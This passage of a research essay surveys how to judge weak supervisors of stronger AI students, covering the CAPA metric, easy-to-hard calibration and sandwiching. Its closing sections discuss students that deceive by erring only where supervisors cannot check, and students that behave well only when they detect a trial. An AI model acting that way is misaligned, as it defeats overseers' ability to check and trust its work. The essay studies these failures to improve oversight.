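Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks one at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach. If p and q are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and every question has k options, then

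chance agreement = p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (k − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a positive value means that their mistakes overlap more than those of unrelated models. In the invented example below, two supervisors each answer 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the untrained student answers 80 correctly. All three models are certain of their answers, so chance agreement between the student and either supervisor is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

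| | Supervisor E | Supervisor F |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 16 | 6 |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 14 | 24 |
| Only the student wrong | 4 | 14 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 62% |
| CAPA | 0.53 | 0 |

Supervisor F correctly labels 14 of the 20 questions the student gets wrong, while E correctly labels only 4. The student already correctly answers 24 of the 30 questions F gets wrong. The student can therefore learn more from F than from E, and should be less likely to copy F's mistakes. Goel and colleagues call this difference in what the two models get right complementary knowledge.

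The experiment used four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion, and 15 language tasks, which made 180 training runs. Students tended to improve more when their mistakes were less like the supervisor's. The correlation between CAPA, which measures this similarity, and the student's improvement was −0.85.

Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts close to guessing has little in common with its supervisor and a lot of room to improve. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35. This is still statistically significant, but similarity then explains only about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement.

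The result also mainly concerns differences between tasks, since each student had only four supervisors on each task. It shows that a student tends to gain more on tasks where its mistakes differ from its supervisor's. It is much weaker evidence that a developer with a fixed task should prefer the least similar supervisor. A developer who relied on CAPA alone would even choose a terrible supervisor, because one that answers by flipping a coin has a CAPA of about 0, the same as F.

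The averages across all runs suggest how much a supervisor can add:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student after clean labels (strong ceiling) | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right | 89.2% |

The last row is almost 3 points above the strong ceiling, because supervisors sometimes answered correctly where the ceiling model didn't. On those questions, the weakly trained students were right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge from the supervisor. That may give the supervisor too much credit, because a second copy of the ceiling model, trained from a different random starting point, would also get some of those questions right by luck. When the ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong, the students were right 71.9%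 of the time, so they didn't copy most of the supervisor's mistakes on such questions.

CAPA needs clean labels only to estimate the two models' accuracies, and a modest sample is enough for that. Observed agreement can be calculated without labels. Goel and colleagues tested CAPA only on tasks with a fixed set of answers, and their findings are correlational. CAPA also mixes similarity with confidence. Suppose a model gives every correct answer a probability of 0.6 on yes-or-no questions. When it is compared with an exact copy of itself, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. For models that are often unsure, a developer should also calculate CAPA from the answers they choose rather than the probabilities they assign.

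Xue and colleagues' measure ranks supervisors by the student's final error, while Goel and colleagues' measure predicts how much the student improves. The two can seem to favor opposite kinds of supervisor, since Xue and colleagues' results favor one whose features can express whatever the student's can. A supervisor can score well on both, but its features must be rich enough for the task and its remaining mistakes must fall on different questions from the student's.

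Supervisors whose mistakes differ from the student's may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

This also affects developers who lack clean labels and so have another model grade the student. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). If the grader makes the same errors as the supervisor, it will accept the mistakes the student copied, which will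 make an inadequate supervisor seem adequate.

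## Judging a supervisor when nobody can check the answers

All the criteria so far need clean labels somewhere, if only to test whether the criterion works. But the main reason to study weak supervision is that people can't check some work. Nobody has clean labels for that work, and a developer can't tell from weak labels alone how often the weak labels are wrong. The developer then has to get evidence from easier questions, from a trial in which experts know more than the supervisors, or from supervisors assisted by an AI system.

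### Calibrating on easy questions

Suppose a company wants a model to find mistakes in mathematical proofs that are too advanced for its staff. It could use school problems to measure how often a supervisor errs and how much error the student can tolerate, then apply the results to the proofs. This works only if the company can predict how often the supervisor errs on harder material, and if training that works on easy problems also works on hard ones.

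A formula from educational testing shows why error rates are hard to extrapolate. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, use it to estimate how difficult questions are for language models. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, then

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

For an invented supervisor with an ability of 3, this gives:

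| Difficulty of the questions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error rate | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Forecast from the two easiest levels, assuming a steady rise | 5% | 12% | 19% | 26% |

The developer who can check only the two easiest levels would expect an error rate at the hardest level that is about half the true one. Using the formula instead of a straight line requires knowing how difficult the hard questions are. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty from thousands of models' marked answers, which is impossible if nobody can mark the answers. Human impressions of difficulty are a poor replacement. For example, the number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

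Several studies have tested whether training carries over from easy questions to hard ones. Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles with Elo ratings, which measure how hard people find them. They trained models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300. Training raised the models' average accuracy across all puzzles, but on those rated 2,000 or more, the models did about as well as before or slightly worse. The benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher, so a developer who could check answers only up to that level would not have seen it disappear. The training labels contained no mistakes, so a better supervisor would not have helped.

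Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, got more encouraging results on exam questions, general knowledge and school math. They compared a model that had seen easy examples with one that had seen hard examples and one that had seen none, and tested all three on hard questions:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

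Eight or ten easy examples in Llama-2-70b's prompt recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Examples much easier than the test recovered less. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%.

Kordi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They sorted the questions in six collections into ten levels by how difficult they were for models, then fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The models improved most on neighboring levels. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. Results were similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

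The two studies may disagree because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade, and some questions that are easy for people are hard for models. Labels from people might therefore cover a wider range of difficulty for the student than they seem to. But the chess ratings are also a human measure, and the easy examples didn't help with the hardest chess puzzles.

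A wide range of difficulty also seems to help in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that grade-school problems and very hard ones produced average scores within two points of each other, but a varied mixture generally did better than either. A developer should therefore calibrate on the widest range of questions that someone can check, and see whether results worsen as the questions get harder.

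None of these studies measured how many label errors are tolerable on easy questions and then tested whether that limit held on hard ones. They do suggest an alternative to the weak supervisor, which is to have the same people label easier questions. In a test by Hase and colleagues, labels for easy questions with 10% errors gave better results on college science questions than labels for hard questions with 20% errors. In that case, a supervisor that labeled the hard questions would fail the standard of beating the best alternative, even if its student outperformed it.

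### Long solutions and trained judges

The share of correct final answers can be a misleading measure of a supervisor's quality when the labels are whole solutions. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B either on solutions to hard math problems or on solutions to easier parts of those problems. The model trained on the hard problems scored about 11 points higher on MATH, even though 90% of its training solutions had wrong final answers, compared with 10% for the easier problems. A maximum error rate based on the easier problems would have rejected the more useful solutions.

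The number of faulty steps in a solution mattered more than whether its final answer was wrong. Two teacher models, GPT-4o-mini and Command-R, both got about 90% of the final answers wrong, but Command-R's solutions contained more faulty steps. The student trained on them scored 12 points lower on MATH than the student trained on GPT-4o-mini's. The main comparison is therefore limited evidence about weak supervisors, because its wrong solutions to the hard problems came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the student. A weak supervisor's wrong solutions would probably contain more faulty steps.

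People could also use their labels for easy questions to train a grader for hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to grade each step of a solution, using only problems from the three easier levels of MATH. The grader then supplied rewards for training a student with 7 billion parameters. The student solved 34.0% of MATH-500, which covers all five levels, and did better than students trained on all five levels, whether by imitating solutions or by earning rewards for correct final answers. A grader trained on easy work can thus adequately supervise harder work, but Sun and colleagues could establish this only because MATH has an answer key.

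Ansh proposes calibrating on a different subject of similar difficulty instead of on easier questions. For example, people may be better at checking designs for secure cryptography than research on AI safety simply because they have worked on cryptography for longer. A developer could then test the supervisor and student it plans to use instead of extrapolating from small models to large ones, which failed when Anthropic tried one of its methods on a production model. The developer would still have to argue that the two subjects are alike in the ways that matter, and no measurement described so far can settle that.

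### Non-experts supervise, experts check

Sandwiching is a proposal for testing supervision on people rather than on small models. The student's ability lies between that of non-experts, who supervise it, and that of experts, who check the outcome. Burns and colleagues attribute the idea to Cotra (2021) and Bowman (2022). To test a criterion for choosing supervisors, a developer could proceed as follows:

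1. Choose a task that experts can check and non-experts can't, such as finding risky clauses in contracts.
2. Have several groups of non-experts label the training examples, without help from the experts.
3. Apply the criterion to each group, using only information that would be available in the real case, and record which groups it accepts.
4. Train a student on each group's labels.
5. Have the experts score the students, and count the groups that the criterion wrongly accepted or rejected.

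The standard weak-to-strong experiment is the same test with a small model in place of the non-experts. It is much cheaper, but it leaves out the mistakes humans make. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether the results would be similar if third graders supervised today's strongest models.

The experts' labels aren't perfectly clean either. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts answer about 90% of MMLU questions correctly, but at most 72% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Suppose the experts are wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated to the students'. A student with true accuracy a then gets a score of

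0.9 · a + 0.1 · (1 − a)

| Student | True accuracy | Score from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 85% | 78% |
| Better | 95% | 86% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Copies the experts' mistakes | 90% | 100% |

The first three students are ranked correctly, so the experts can still compare supervisors. But if the required score were 92%, the perfect student would fail and the one that copies the experts would pass. Sandwiching is therefore least reliable for students that are better than the experts.

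A more basic limitation is that the trial uses a task someone can check. A good result gives some reason to trust the criterion, but the supervisors in the trial may know much more about contracts than anyone knows about the work the company eventually wants done.

### Giving the supervisor help

Developers can also make more of the work checkable. Ansh describes a protocol in which a person compares two responses, asks a model to criticize both, and then records which response they prefer and how confident they are. In another protocol, a person breaks a task into parts and gives them to copies of a weaker model. The stronger model then trains on the answers that the person and the weaker models produce together.

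With help, the supervisor is a different one, and the developer has to apply the criterion again. The team's error rate may be lower, but its mistakes may also be easier for the student to learn. In this invented example, a reviewer labels 100 typical contract clauses alone and then with an assistant:

| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 20 | 2 |
| Predictable mistakes | 10 | 16 |
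| Supervisor's error rate | 30% | 18% |
| Error rate of a student that learns only the predictable mistakes | 10% | 16% |

The assistant prevents most of the slips but persuades the reviewer to accept some of its own mistakes. With enough labels, the student can average out the slips, as in the experiments with random errors, so the reviewer without the assistant produces the better student despite being less accurate. The risk is probably greatest if the assistant is closely related to the student, which may already tend to make the same mistakes.

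Training only on the labels that the supervisor is confident about may not solve this. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of weak labels with the highest confidence. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped being useful once 70% to 80% were. Confidence was also a good guide to accuracy for their supervisors, but it might not be for a person whom an assistant has persuaded.

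It may be better to use help to produce a small set of reference labels. A person might spend an hour with an assistant on each of 200 examples and a minute alone on each of 20,000. The company could then judge the quick answers using the careful ones in place of clean labels. Someone would first have to show that the careful answers are accurate enough on questions with known answers, so this approach still depends on sandwiching or something like it.

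### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

Even a supervisor that passes these tests may fail in real use. A strong student may find a person's mistakes easier to predict than a small model's, in which case tests with small models would overestimate how well people can supervise it. The finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes is only weak evidence against this possibility, because those supervisors were small models.

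*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gives a reason today's students may not copy their supervisors exactly. Suppose a weak model can't decide whether a coin always lands heads or always lands tails. If it labels each toss separately, its labels are a random mixture of heads and tails. A stronger student that knows these two theories, but has no notion of a fair coin, can't imitate the mixture. Exact imitation may therefore require a student far stronger than its supervisor, just as emulating an old game console requires a computer much more powerful than the console.

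If that is right, copying could be rare in tests with a moderate gap and common with a larger one. The post also points out that text from weaker AI models in a student's pretraining data would make those models easier to imitate, so small models may stop being a favorable case.

A developer can measure part of the problem using questions with known answers. The developer trains the student to predict a human supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, and then trains it to predict the answers of a small model with a similar error rate. If the student correctly predicts many more of the human's mistakes than the small model's, without also predicting more mistakes that weren't made, the small model is a poor substitute for people.

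### Answers the student may have seen before

Another reason for caution is that weak labels bring out knowledge that comes largely from human work in the pretraining data. For a task beyond human ability, the student may never have seen a good answer. According to the LessWrong post, if weak supervision works by bringing out behavior from the pretraining data, its limit is roughly the best human performance in that data, though neural networks might go somewhat further because of how they generalize.

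This problem is different from memorizing test questions. Hase and colleagues recommend tests that are private or written after the model's pretraining, which guards against memorized answers. But answering a new chemistry question still takes a skill that many people demonstrate in the model's pretraining data.

The main reply is the 2023 image experiment, in which students outperformed AlexNet without having seen labeled pictures in pretraining. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that the student has never seen anyone use. However, the experiment covered only one task, recognizing objects in photographs, which people do well, so it provides little evidence about knowledge that no person has.

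Prompting the student gives a rough check on how much weight a calibration task deserves. Burns and colleagues suspect that familiarity from pretraining helps prompted models more than fine-tuned ones. If the student already does a task well when prompted, there is little ability left for the labels to elicit. Developers should give more weight to tasks the student does poorly when prompted but well after training on clean labels.

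### Students that err where the supervisor can't see

A student might also do well on everything its supervisor understands and badly on the rest. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for this pattern in models that had to pick the more harmless of two responses. They trained one copy of each student on the weak labels alone and another on the same labels plus a conflicting goal, which was either a reward for harmful choices or 4,000 examples that favored helpful responses. The second copy got some questions wrong that the first got right.

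Their "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes on questions that the strong model could answer and the supervisor couldn't. A model counted as able to answer a question if, after training on clean labels, it gave the right response a probability of at least 75%. When the strong models were reward models, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest version of GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap between the strong model and the supervisor widened.

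A score above zero doesn't show that the student's mistakes were concentrated on questions its supervisor couldn't answer. If 40% of all the questions are ones that only the strong model can answer, random mistakes would give a score of 0.4. Yang and colleagues compared the score with the share of such questions for one supervisor, GPT-2-XL, and found that the score grew faster as the students became stronger. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

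A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are less certain or more often wrong on questions it doesn't know, so they do less to hold the student to the original goal, and a conflicting goal has more effect. This would also explain why training only on correct, confident labels didn't help. Those labels come from questions the supervisor knows, which leaves the student without guidance on the others. Using an intermediate model, as in the chess experiments, lowered the scores, but not to zero.

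Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern without any conflicting goal, but acknowledge that they couldn't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels. For judging a supervisor, the cause of the mistakes matters less than where they are. Suppose a student is 95% accurate on questions its supervisor can check and 70% accurate on the rest. If 80% of the test questions are checkable, the student scores 90% on the test. If only 20% of the real work is checkable, its accuracy there is 75%. The supervisor's checks wouldn't reveal the drop, because the additional mistakes are on questions it can't check.

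A developer should therefore report the student's accuracy separately for questions the supervisor does and doesn't know, and compare both with the accuracy of the same student trained on clean labels. Sandwiching makes this possible because the experts can score the questions that the non-experts couldn't. The result for questions the supervisor doesn't know is the better guide to how the student will perform on work that nobody can check.

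Even that result could be misleading if the student can tell the trial from real use and behaves well only in the trial. Ansh discusses a test in which one team prepares copies of the student that try to undermine the supervision, and another team has to show that its method still works. He thinks this is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods, since the first team can build in behavior that no real model would be capable of. But he is unsure how else developers could become confident that such methods work on a student trying to defeat them.
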